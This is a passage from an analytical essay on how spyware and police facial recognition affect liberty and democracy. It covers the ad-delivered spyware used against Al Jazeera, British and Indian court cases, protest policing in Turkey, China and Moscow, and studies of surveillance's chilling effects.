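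As in Italy, a state agency with legal powers requested the surveillance of Brejza in Poland. The cases differ in what followed, as nobody has accused the Italian services of putting doctored messages on television. On the public evidence, Italy is the weakest of the five cases for a harm to democracy, but the harm to liberty, justified or not, is as clear there as in any of the others.

### Al Jazeera: spyware inside an advertisement

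In 2024 Al Jazeera's technical staff noticed unusual patterns on devices that some of its journalists used. The patterns continued into 2025, and the broadcaster asked Citizen Lab to investigate and gave it network logs. The results, published in October 2026, are the first technical demonstration that targeted advertisements have been used to infect devices with zero-click spyware, according to Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026).

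The attack relied on online advertising auctions. When somebody opens a web page or an app, advertisers bid within a fraction of a second to show that person an advertisement. The Israeli company Discover-Tech took part in these auctions, often with advertisements for ordinary goods such as phones or earphones. Kaňuchová (2026) explains in *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* that Discover-Tech's customers could pick out an individual by the device's advertising ID, a browser cookie or an internet address. When an advertisement loaded, it contacted Discover-Tech's server, which checked whether the viewer was a target. Most viewers got an empty reply, but a target's device received code that led to infection without the owner clicking on anything. The advertising exchanges never handled that code, so they had little chance of noticing it.

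Citizen Lab attributes the spyware with high confidence to Candiru, an Israeli company that now operates as Integrity Labs. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) describes the evidence. Logs showed that infected devices contacted Discover-Tech's systems after an advertisement appeared, then connected to a Candiru server. The investigators also compared a sample from Al Jazeera with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021.

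Journalists have reported the scale of the attack inconsistently. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports infected devices belonging to at least 45 journalists. More careful accounts say that the attack targeted at least 45 devices. Some of these were certainly infected, but 45 is not a count of infections.

The advertisements also affected many people who were not hacking targets. Discover-Tech won about 442 million advertising slots between March and June 2026, after the attacks on Al Jazeera. Only a tiny fraction of its advertisements had any link to Candiru, according to the security firm Confiant, whose findings appear in BNN Bloomberg's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (2026). Yet that fraction directed millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers, probably so that the company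 could track them. Delivering spyware by advertisement therefore also collects a little information about many people, much as a face-scanning camera does.

Citizen Lab has not named the government behind the operation. Eldin (2026), who used to work for the network, argues in *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers* that Israel is responsible whoever the customer was. He points out that every company in the chain is Israeli and that Israel's Defense Ministry licenses such exports. He also notes that Israel killed at least a dozen of Al Jazeera's journalists in Gaza during the same years.

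Licensing a spyware sale is a serious responsibility, but it is different from reading the victims' messages. The maker's nationality is also a poor guide to the customer's. In 2020 hackers used spyware from NSO Group, an Israeli company, to breach 36 devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists. CyberScoop's *Zero-click iPhone exploit, NSO Group spyware used to target Mideast journalists* reports that Citizen Lab suspected the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

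Al Jazeera called the targeting of journalists an "assault on press freedom and the public's right to knowledge" in an article that the Grenada Chronicle republished as *Israeli ad-tech firm helped spy on Al Jazeera devices* (2026). An assault on either one is a harm to democracy.

### When the watcher is a foreign state

A reporter loses as much privacy when a foreign agency reads their messages as when their own government does. But self-government always belongs to a particular people, and when the agency is foreign, it is not obvious which people have lost any self-government.

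Al Jazeera is based in Qatar, a monarchy whose citizens do not elect their government, so the hack can hardly have interfered with an election there. The South China Morning Post describes the network as owned by the Qatari state, so someone could reasonably call spying on it ordinary espionage by one state against another.

If the spies were after Qatar's diplomatic plans, this may be mostly true. But Al Jazeera also has viewers across the Middle East, many of whom live under governments that control the local press. When an official in one of those countries stops talking to the network, his fellow citizens lose information. State ownership is a better reason to distrust what Al Jazeera broadcasts about Qatar than to disregard what it finds out about everyone else.

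Spyware used abroad may also harm the citizens of the state that uses it. If an elected government hacks a foreign newsroom to find out which of its own officials has been talking to reporters, its voters suffer the same harm as Koukakis's readers.

When a government spies on people abroad, its own electorate's approval does not answer their complaint, because they have no vote there. In the other cases, the people who might approve the surveillance and the people who might suffer from it mostly belong to the same electorate. But if a parliament voted unanimously to hack Al Jazeera, the journalists and viewers abroad could not vote it out at the next election. In Pettit's terms, such power is arbitrary to its targets because they have no share in controlling it. The Italian activists at least had Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services.

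Researchers call some of this transnational repression, but they define the term differently. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) quotes the United Nations human rights office, which uses it for acts by a state or its proxy to deter, silence or punish criticism of that state from outside its territory. Citizen Lab describes the digital version as states targeting people in exile or in a diaspora. A Lebanese reporter targeted by a country she writes about but has never lived in would fall under the UN's definition but not obviously under Citizen Lab's. The UN's definition also requires that the state intend to deter, silence or punish criticism. Until it is known which government attacked Al Jazeera, and why, it is too early to be sure that the attack meets that definition.

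Harrison and Wisniak recount a 2022 Citizen Lab interview with a woman who had moved to Belgium after 15 years as an activist in Yemen. She said somebody hacked her device and leaked her wedding photographs, in which she was not wearing a hijab. People attacked her online, and she began to censor herself and eventually cut back her advocacy. She still fears for her safety in Belgium.

Solove would call the leak exposure, and it did her a grave wrong regardless of its effect on politics. It also silenced her, which matters to two countries. Where a government or a militia has silenced its critics at home, the ones abroad may be among the few who can still report on it and organise against it. People who hope to govern themselves one day need some of that reporting and organising to continue. It therefore makes sense to speak of democratic harm in Yemen, or from Dubai's cameras, even though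 neither place is a democracy, as long as some of that work still goes on.

Belgium may be harmed too, because a foreign government influences who takes part in Belgian public life when an exile stays away from a lawful demonstration in Brussels out of fear for her relatives at home. Harrison and Wisniak add that facial recognition could have the same effect, since a government could compare a single photograph of a demonstration abroad with its own databases. They give no case in which a government has done this.

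A foreign police officer would need Belgium's consent to question the woman in her flat. Hacking her phone can get the same answers, but states much less clearly treat this sort of digital operation as a breach of their territory. Harrison and Wisniak argue that states should treat it as law enforcement abroad, which international law already prohibits, rather than as intelligence gathering, which governments tend to tolerate. That seems right when the purpose is to punish or frighten someone, but it is less clear when an agency only listens.

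### Whose phones get checked

Each of these cases came to light because someone was able to investigate. The Serbian investigators started from Apple's warnings, and Al Jazeera's technical department could spot odd traffic and had logs to hand over. A freelance reporter in a provincial town has no such department or logs. Citizen Lab's researchers warned in 2020 that the move to zero-click attacks would make abuse more likely to go undetected, CyberScoop reported.

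Surveys of the industry have the same problem. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, catalogued spyware in West Asia and North Africa from news reports, court documents, leaks and corporate records. There is almost no other way to do it, but the result shows only where spyware has come to light, so a country with no free press and no independent courts may appear to have none.

The bias in whose phones get examined probably makes spyware look like more of a threat to democracy, and less of a threat to private people, than it is. To take invented numbers, suppose an agency hacks 100 phones, 20 belonging to journalists, activists and politicians and 80 to people with no public role. If a specialist examines one in four of the political phones but only one in a hundred of the others, the public will hear of 5 political victims and about 1 other on average, and will conclude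 that more than 80% of the hacking is political when the true share is 20%. The bias does not cast doubt on individual findings, such as that of Pegasus on the rector's phone.

Confirmed victims may still learn very little about who spied on them and why. Rijtano writes that the authorities in Spain and Hungary have cited national security when victims asked for this basic information.

The political effects are even harder to establish. Nobody can observe how the Polish election would have gone without the broadcast. Pollsters could have asked voters at the time whether it had changed their minds, but people are poor judges of what persuaded them, and those who stayed home because politics seemed dirty might not have said so. In Serbia, researchers could compare student attendance at meetings before and after the news of the hacking, but they would have to separate the effect of spyware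 from the effects of exams, weather and police violence.

Stories lost to spyware leave almost no record. Koukakis cannot list the articles that would have come from calls he never received. To measure that loss, an editor would need a log of every source who called the newsroom before the hack was known, and careful sources would not want to be in it.

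## Facial recognition in streets and at protests

Investigators know about spyware only from the few phones they have examined. Facial recognition in the street is easier to study, at least in Britain, where police forces publish how many faces they scan and how often the software raises an alert. British police mostly use it to look for wanted people on busy streets. Police elsewhere have used similar software to find student protesters, and Moscow police have used it to stop people before they had protested.

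### Cameras on British streets

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, two people's legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition cameras, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) report one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024, when 2.1% of all alerts were false. The force raised its match threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. It then counted no false alerts among 453 alerts in the last months of 2024, and 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. Officers did not approach the person in four of those 12 cases.

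This record is far better than the one in the earlier example of a crowd of 20,000. At 2024 rates, such a crowd would set off about 28 alerts, of which fewer than one on average would be false. The software makes fewer mistakes than the example assumed, and more of the people walking past are wanted, about one in 700. Longer watchlists produce more false alerts, and London's held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024. In the National Physical Laboratory's test at the old threshold, the system wrongly flagged 1 passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 names on the list and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000.

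Arrest figures are less consistent. Statewatch (2026), a group that monitors policing in Europe, reports that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, or one for every 39,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police's own annual report lists 962 arrests from about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, or one for every 3,300. The arrest rate is unlikely to have fallen that much in a few months, so the two London counts probably cover different things. Essex Police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, or one for every 19,000.

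Other deployments use shorter lists and often find nobody.

| Deployment | Names on watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts or matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holyhead ferry port, 10–12 November 2025 | 1,942 | 2,038 | 0 |
| Cheshunt, shopping centre, 19 December 2025 | 840 | 51,320 | 0 |
| Watford, high street, 27 February 2026 | 1,116 | 56,232 | 1 |
| Norwich, city centre, 22 March 2026 | Unknown | Over 50,000 | 2 |
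| Stevenage, town centre, 1 May 2026 | 1,129 | 19,389 | 0 |
| Hatfield, festival, 23 May 2026 | 1,109 | 13,042 | 0 |
| Norwich, November 2026 | Unknown | Over 7,000 | 0 |

The Holyhead row comes from the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, and Hertfordshire Constabulary publishes the figures for its four towns. Rimmer (2026) reports in *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich* that police used two vans for three and a half hours in the first Norwich trial. Together, the seven deployments scanned about 200,000 faces and produced three alerts or matches.

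Facial recognition can find no matches even when the software works. If 1,000 wanted people were spread evenly across Britain, a crowd of 50,000 would contain fewer than one of them on average. Police forces presumably list mostly local people, which makes a match more likely, but a crowd is still unlikely to include anyone on a short list.

Any harm from the second Norwich deployment fell on 7,000 people individually. It was very small for each of them, provided the software deleted their facial data at once, as Norfolk Police said it did in March. Few of them would want more than an apology. A vote in favour of the cameras would not undo the scans, though it would answer anyone who complained that nobody had asked them. This is a harm to liberty on all three sorting questions.

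In February 2024, a facial recognition camera near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Thompson volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners out of gangs. Police officers stopped him and, although they doubted that they had the right man, questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He satisfied them with a picture of his passport on his phone.

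The police later paid him to settle the part of his claim that concerned this stop. The payment compensated him for the wrong, but he says he is still afraid it will happen again, and money may not cure that fear. The stop did not affect any election or protest.

### Two British rulings

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, brought the first major British case. He said that South Wales Police had scanned him twice, once while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and once while he was protesting outside an arms fair in 2018. He relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only "in accordance with the law".

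The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in 2020 because the force's rules left too much to individual officers. They did not make clear who could go on a watchlist, and one category covered anyone the police wanted intelligence about. They also gave no criteria for where officers could put the cameras. The court did not object to the cameras themselves. It approved of the immediate deletion of unmatched faces, which it called crucial, and it judged the effect on him to be negligible. Holgate and Farbey recount its view that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give this effect more weight.

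The court therefore reasoned from privacy, even though one of the two scans took place at a protest. Its refusal to add up small effects makes sense for shoppers, since a thousand people who each lose almost nothing have not together suffered a great wrong. It makes less sense for protesters. If cameras persuade one marcher in ten to stay home, each absent marcher loses little, but the march is a tenth smaller, and governments pay attention to the size of marches.

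Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, describes Thompson's case as the second major challenge to the technology in England and Wales. Thompson's fellow claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and often attends or organises protests. They challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024 after reviewing its older rules. Besides Article 8, they relied on Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly.

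Both sides agreed that all three articles raised the same issue. A policy that restricts any of these rights must have what lawyers call the quality of law. People must be able to find it and roughly foresee how it will affect them, and it must not give officers so much discretion that its scope depends on their will. This is close to Pettit's idea of arbitrary power, although the judges asked only whether the rules constrained officers, not whether passers-by had any share in controlling them.

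The policy allows the police to use live facial recognition at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect a major event or important infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The force divides the map into hexagons with 200-metre sides and scores each one by the number of crimes, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened.

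Each situation has its own list of people the police may look for, such as suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts. Under the policy, officers should also treat some places, including clinics, places of worship and polling stations, as sensitive because of what a visit might reveal.

Thompson and Carlo argued that these rules still let officers choose almost any crowded place. In April 2026 the judges disagreed and dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on why, whom and where to scan limited one another, and that officers must consider whether each deployment is proportionate. They stressed that they were not deciding whether the cameras were a good idea.

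The claim rested on freedom of assembly as well as privacy, but freedom of assembly had little separate effect on the result. Everyone agreed that the articles raised a single issue, so the judges did not have to consider whether scanning a march does a different kind of harm from scanning a high street. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) gives weight to the officers' duty to consider whether the cameras will deter lawful protest, and calls this assessment "a real and effective safeguard". However, a senior police officer makes the assessment of the force's own cameras, and it would be a stronger safeguard if somebody outside the force made it.

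The judges might have gone further if the claimants had asked them to. The claimants did not argue that any use of the cameras was disproportionate, and the judges excluded or disregarded much of Carlo's evidence because it was opinion. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the decision was set to be appealed.

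Less than a month later, Statewatch reports, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at a "Unite the Kingdom" march in mid-May 2026. Under the policy, officers may scan people at an event only if they have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. If they looked for violent suspects and deleted the images of everyone else, they may have protected both the marchers and the people who disagreed with them. If the scanning harmed democracy, it did so by keeping people away, which harmed them and made the march smaller. Compensating them would not make the march any larger. Majority approval of the scanning would not do much to remedy the harm either, because protesters are often a minority trying to change the majority's mind.

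### A scanner in an officer's hand

The ruling covers only cameras whose use the police announce with signs and notices, not the handheld devices that the Metropolitan Police has been trying out for searches on the spot. A handheld search checks far fewer faces than a camera van, which scans everybody who passes. But the officer chooses whom to check, and may choose badly or unfairly. Scanning everybody at least prevents an officer's prejudices from deciding whose face the software checks.

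American immigration officers already use such a tool on a large scale. The news outlet 404 Media revealed in 2025 that they had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a face with government photographs, including those taken at the border. According to an internal document the outlet obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

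For most people scanned, the harm is to liberty, but democracy is also harmed if officers use the app on people who are observing them. Ars Technica reported on a Minnesota woman who followed immigration officers in January 2026 to observe their work. She said in a court declaration that an officer addressed her by name and told her that the officers had facial recognition. A few days later, the government cancelled her membership of a scheme that speeds travellers through border checks.

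The timing does not prove that one led to the other, and she was driving her own car, so the officer could have got her name from the number plate. If the cancellation was a punishment, the government could undo most of the harm to her by restoring her membership, but the effect on other observers who heard the story and stayed home would be harder to undo. Those observers are a check on officers who work largely out of public view, and a majority that approves of the officers' work has no good reason to want it done unobserved.

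### A protest in Delhi

Around 20 June 2026, students and youth groups began a sit-in and hunger strike at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi. They were angry about the leak of an exam paper for NEET-UG, the entrance test for Indian medical schools. They had police permission, and the crowd reportedly exceeded 10,000 at its peak, according to the petition that Rahim (2026), a member of the upper house of parliament, later brought to the Supreme Court.

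The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports the petitioner's allegation that the police filmed protesters, journalists and bystanders with fixed cameras, drones and a mobile command vehicle. His lawyer told the court that they had also used camera glasses. The police then allegedly extracted the protesters' faces and linked them to permanent national criminal databases, while private companies stored the data. The petition adds that the police had earlier described the technology as a way to trace missing persons and identify the dead, and that they admitted in reply to an information request that they had never assessed its effect on privacy.

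In July the central government told the Delhi High Court that the police routinely film every protest. Thapliyal (2026), in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*, reports that the government found the protesters' claim to privacy ironic. This argument has some merit because people go to a protest to be seen, but few of them want the police to add their names to a file.

At a Supreme Court hearing on 3 August, counsel argued that the government could have identified all the protesters only by using facial recognition. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, replied that it had also used social media and other sources (Live Law, 2026). Two weeks later, the police said in a sworn statement that the software captured only people with criminal records (Jain, 2026, *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*).

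The two accounts can both be true if every protester whom the software identified had a record, but that needs checking. The software has to compare everybody's face with the list to find the people who have records. As in London, it matters whether the police delete the faces that don't match, and the petition alleges that they don't. It also matters what counts as a record. If the list includes people whom the police charged at earlier protests, the software will identify people who have protested before.

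Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reported in August that the Supreme Court had issued notice on Rahim's petition, calling on the government and the police to respond. On 3 November the court issued notice on another plea, which concerns facial surveillance at designated protest sites and seems to have arisen from protests against the chief election commissioner. *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (Jain, 2026) reports that one of the judges, Joymalya Bagchi, asked the question in its title.

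An Indian court has a good starting point in the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, where judges wrote that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in a public place. But if the court treats the matter only as one of privacy, it may overlook the difference between scanning people at Jantar Mantar, a protest site, and scanning them on a shopping street. The court could order the police to delete the pictures, one of the remedies the petition seeks, which would repair much of the harm to the people who were scanned but do less for students who decide to stay away from the next protest.

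Rahim also asks the court to forbid facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law that authorises and regulates it. The News Minute reports that he called the surveillance of thousands of people unconstitutional. A law would fix the lack of any rules, which is a serious fault. It would do less to protect protests against the government, because the government's majority would write it. To protect such protests, it would need limits that protesters could enforce against that majority.

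### After the march

Indian judges are still examining what the police did. Police in Turkey and China have gone further by using surveillance to find people at home after protests.

In March 2025 the Turkish authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival, and large protests followed. Within about a week the police had detained nearly 1,900 people, according to the interior minister. Many students covered their faces. Lawyers and protesters told reporters that the police had used facial recognition on footage of the crowds and then detained people in dawn raids. Outsiders can't check how the police found each person, and some detainees had posted pictures of themselves that could have identified them. The state could compensate a wrongly identified student for a night in a cell. But the protests were about whether voters would be able to choose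 the government's leading opponent, and no payment to the students would restore that choice. Erdoğan's supporters also couldn't consent to its loss on behalf of everyone else.

The best-documented Chinese case is from late November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the government's Covid restrictions and, in some places, its censorship. The New York Times reported that the police traced protesters through their faces and phones. A man in his twenties named Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest in Beijing, and changed his jacket when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. The police called him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later officers were at his door, though he had not told them where he lived.

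Zhang had evaded the cameras, but it made no difference. A ban on facial recognition alone would not have helped him, and a protester elsewhere who worries only about cameras may be worrying about the wrong thing. It is also hard to blame facial recognition for a democratic harm when the police have several other ways to identify protesters. Facial recognition removes one of the few ways to protest anonymously, and it matters most where the others, such as leaving the phone at home, still work.

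China does restrict some uses of facial recognition. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, organisations that verify people by their faces generally have to offer another method too. The rules protect a tenant who does not want her property manager to scan her face at the gate, but they would not have protected Zhang from the police. A country can therefore give its citizens more liberty in daily life without allowing them any more opposition.

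### Before the march: Moscow

The police in Moscow have used Sfera, a facial recognition system on the metro, to detain people before a protest takes place. Reuters interviewed past protesters who had been detained and reported in 2023 that officers stopped them in the metro on days when the authorities expected trouble, though most had done nothing that day except take a train. The officers often held them for a few hours and then let them go.

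Three hours at a police station is a smaller loss of liberty than many false arrests, and courts could compensate each person at little cost. But the purpose of the detentions was to keep people off the streets, and compensation cannot give those who never reached the square the chance to join that protest. People who heard about the detentions also learned that joining one march could mean being stopped before the next. Majority support for the government could not excuse this. These three points suggest that the detentions harmed democracy as well as liberty.

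Nikolay Glukhin's case shows that even a one-person protest can lead the police to track someone down. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner that said so. The police saw pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro about a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, less than €300, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration using a quickly assembled object.

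Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, first to identify him from pictures and then to find him on the metro. The judges could find no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him, and the government did not deny using the software.

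The court found that his conviction violated Article 10, on freedom of expression, because he had obstructed and endangered nobody and the Russian courts had given no good reason to punish him. It found that the use of the software violated Article 8, on private life, and protest was central to that reasoning too. The judges held that using such intrusive technology against someone who was peacefully expressing an opinion was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". The purpose of the search made the invasion of his privacy worse. This reasoning combines the two harms more usefully than the British agreement that privacy and protest raised the same issue, because it explains why a search for a man with a cardboard figure is worse than a search for a burglar.

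### London and Moscow

The software does not explain the difference between the two cities. Cameras in both turn faces into numbers and compare them with a list, and either police force could use its existing equipment to look for protesters. How each system handles unmatched faces matters, but that is a setting someone can change.

Most of the difference between police facial recognition in London and Moscow comes from the watchlists rather than the cameras. London's policy allows the police to list suspects, people wanted by the courts, some offenders and missing persons, while Moscow's police looked for people because they had protested.

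A rule about who goes on the list is not enough to protect protesters, however. The Metropolitan Police may look for anyone wanted by the courts, whatever the offence. In a country that prosecutes people for peaceful protest, the same rule would put protesters on the list. Kotov, who was later sentenced to prison, would have been a lawful target if he had failed to appear in court. British law allows much more protest than Russian law, but it criminalises some forms of disruptive protest, so a demonstrator who misses a hearing could end up on a London watchlist. Whether that is acceptable depends on how broadly those offences are defined.

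The written rules on facial recognition in Russia and Britain were once more alike than one might expect. The Russian law in Glukhin's case let the police process biometric data for the administration of justice, with hardly any limits on whom they could look for or where. The Court of Appeal had found much the same two gaps in the rules used by South Wales Police. British forces wrote better rules after that ruling, but these are still largely police policies that a chief officer can rewrite, and Parliament has not passed a law specifically on facial recognition. The European Union has legislated limits on live identification, but they do not apply in Britain.

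Courts probably matter most over time. Bridges won his case, and police forces changed their rules. John Catt, a peaceful demonstrator whom British police had earlier recorded on an extremism database, won on privacy grounds at the European Court of Human Rights. Russian courts upheld Glukhin's fine, and by the time the European court ruled in his favour, Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and passed a law against carrying out the court's judgments. An independent court can make a police force give up a bad list, but only after the force has drawn it up and somebody has found out about it.

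Outsiders may struggle to find out who is on a watchlist. London's police delete each list within 24 hours, which protects the people on it but prevents anyone from inspecting it later. During Thompson's case, his lawyers noticed that some lists had the same number of names, and they argued that the police had reused one list in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain the matching numbers, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants had not prepared their case in a way that let the court decide the point reliably. An observer beside the van can count how many people the police stop but cannot check whether they are all wanted for crimes.

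## Does being watched change political behaviour?

The claim that surveillance harms democracy beyond its direct victims depends largely on people staying away from political events because of it. Police can count the faces their cameras scan at a march, but not the people who stayed at home because of the cameras. Richards thought surveillance would make a whole public more timid, and Schneier on Security predicts "profound chilling effects" on democracy from AI surveillance. Researchers can test both predictions because they concern how people behave.

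Studies of surveillance measure three different things, which people on both sides of the argument tend to confuse. Some researchers ask people whether surveillance frightens them, some record whether people act differently, and a few look for a change in political outcomes, such as fewer protests. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others. A nurse may tell a pollster that cameras worry her and go to the march anyway. If she stays at home, the government may not notice one fewer marcher. A protest movement can also collapse because the police have locked up its organisers, even if its members are as brave as ever.

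Surveys measure fear better than behaviour. After Snowden's disclosures, 28% of respondents to a PEN America survey of writers said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. Penney (2016) cites the survey in *Chilling Effects* but warns that people tend to claim more concern for privacy than their behaviour shows.

### What people read after Snowden

Jonathon Penney used Wikipedia's counts of how often people open each article to measure what they did. He chose 48 articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under "terrorism" when it monitors social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He assumed that readers might hesitate to look up such subjects if they thought the government was watching, even if they did not know the list. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014, or about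 50,000 per article per month.

Newspapers began reporting on Snowden's documents on 6 June 2013. Penney compared the level and trend of views in the 17 months before that June with those in the 15 months from June onwards. Views fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and by more for the subjects that survey respondents considered most sensitive.

Views fell more for sensitive subjects, which suggests that fear played a part, since a general loss of interest in terrorism should have affected all the articles more evenly. But part of the fall may be due to the Boston Marathon bombing, less than two months before the disclosures. The bombing may have led many people to read about bombs, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. The figures count views, not people, so they cannot show whether many readers became a little more careful or a few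 stopped altogether.

Other records suggest smaller or shorter-lived effects. Penney describes a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, using data that ended in December 2013. Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that protects its users' anonymity, and concluded that the changes "faded quickly".

The disclosures probably changed what some people looked up, though it is unclear for how long. A voter who avoids the article on dirty bombs may be a slightly worse judge of anti-terrorism policy, which is a small loss under Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding. The data on page views and searches cannot show whether anyone voted differently or stayed away from a protest.

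### Reminding people that they are watched

Experimenters can rule out the effect of other news by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq. She asked how likely they would be to like it, share it, comment on it or write a post on the same subject. She had randomly assigned 121 of them to also read, several times, that the National Security Agency monitors citizens online.

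Stoycheff tested the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it seem even less popular. On average, reminding people of surveillance made no difference, even to those who thought most Americans disagreed with them. She found an effect only when she also considered whether people thought the surveillance was justified. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, supporters of surveillance spoke up more when they were in the majority and less when they were in the minority, and people who merely tolerated it did the same to a lesser degree.

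If that is right, surveillance silences people who trust the government more than it silences the government's critics. But the finding comes from dividing a small sample several ways, and Stoycheff asked people about their support for surveillance after the reminder, so the reminder may have influenced their answers. She also measured what they said they would do about a fictional post. Her experiment is often cited as proof that surveillance silences minorities, but it found no overall effect, and that result deserves as much attention.

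*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in Kazakhstan, where hundreds of people had died in the unrest of January 2022. In November 2023, 5,025 people answered an online survey with three politically sensitive questions, including whether protesting for political change is justified. Before answering, some read that the government might be able to see what they did online, some read that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read neither.

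In the experiment in Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance cut the share of people who answered the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not, perhaps because better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. Skipping a question is a small act, but it is actual behaviour rather than a stated intention. Most Kazakhs presumably already know that the state may be watching, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more reminder and probably understates the effect of surveillance itself.

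In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 people in Switzerland for six weeks. They contacted each person 19 times, each time choosing at random whether to show them an account of how companies or governments collect and analyse people's online data. After reading an account, people felt less comfortable than usual searching for information, sharing opinions or disclosing personal details. But those who had read more accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who had read fewer. This comparison is a weak test, though, because random selection will have given most people similar numbers of accounts. The discomfort may also pass quickly, as Preibusch's results suggest.

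Festic and colleagues also list studies that found little or no chilling, or even the opposite. When Germany introduced a law against online hate speech, researchers who examined more than 7 million comments on public Facebook pages found slightly more deletions but no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey that questioned 504 people twice found no direct effect of the national security law on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear was associated with greater care about privacy and more political activity. Both studies concern laws against certain kinds of speech, not surveillance, and the Hong Kong survey could not include opponents who were too frightened to answer it. Still, the Hong Kong result suggests that fear of a law does not always lead people to censor themselves.

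### Activists, reporters and their sources

Most people in these experiments had no particular reason to think that a government was interested in them. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 44 people who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They were opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists.

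Many of them said they censored themselves. A Ugandan whom nervous broadcasters had asked to tone down his remarks said, "now I have to talk in parables." Others said that acquaintances had begun to avoid them. Activists also came to suspect one another of informing. One Zimbabwean described giving up on big demonstrations and holding small ones among trusted friends. Fear could plausibly change political outcomes in this way, because a movement that admits only people its members already trust can hardly grow.

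These interviews show how surveillance affects its targets and, at second hand, the people around them. Without a comparison group, they cannot show how common the effects are. It is also hard to separate the fear of being watched from the fear of what comes next, which in Zimbabwe can include torture and disappearance. Murray and colleagues expect similar, if milder, effects elsewhere. They cite British research on anti-fracking protests, in which landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after the police contacted them.

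The interviews may understate the damage because the sample did not include people who had given up politics altogether. They also contain signs of resistance. A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people who were afraid to post it themselves. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a paper about opponents of an oil pipeline in Uganda, reviews research suggesting that joining a group makes activists more visible to the state but also teaches them how to avoid surveillance.

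Journalists worry mainly about losing sources. Samar Al Halal, a digital security specialist, interviewed journalists and forensic analysts for a study that the International Federation of Journalists published in April 2026. The study concluded that sources refuse to talk and reporters drop investigations, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *New research paints a bleak picture of industrial-scale surveillance threats*. Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian journalist targeted with Pegasus, asked, "Who the hell wants to talk to me after this?" In 2022, the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Zero-click spyware* found the same fear among people with no proof that they had been hacked.

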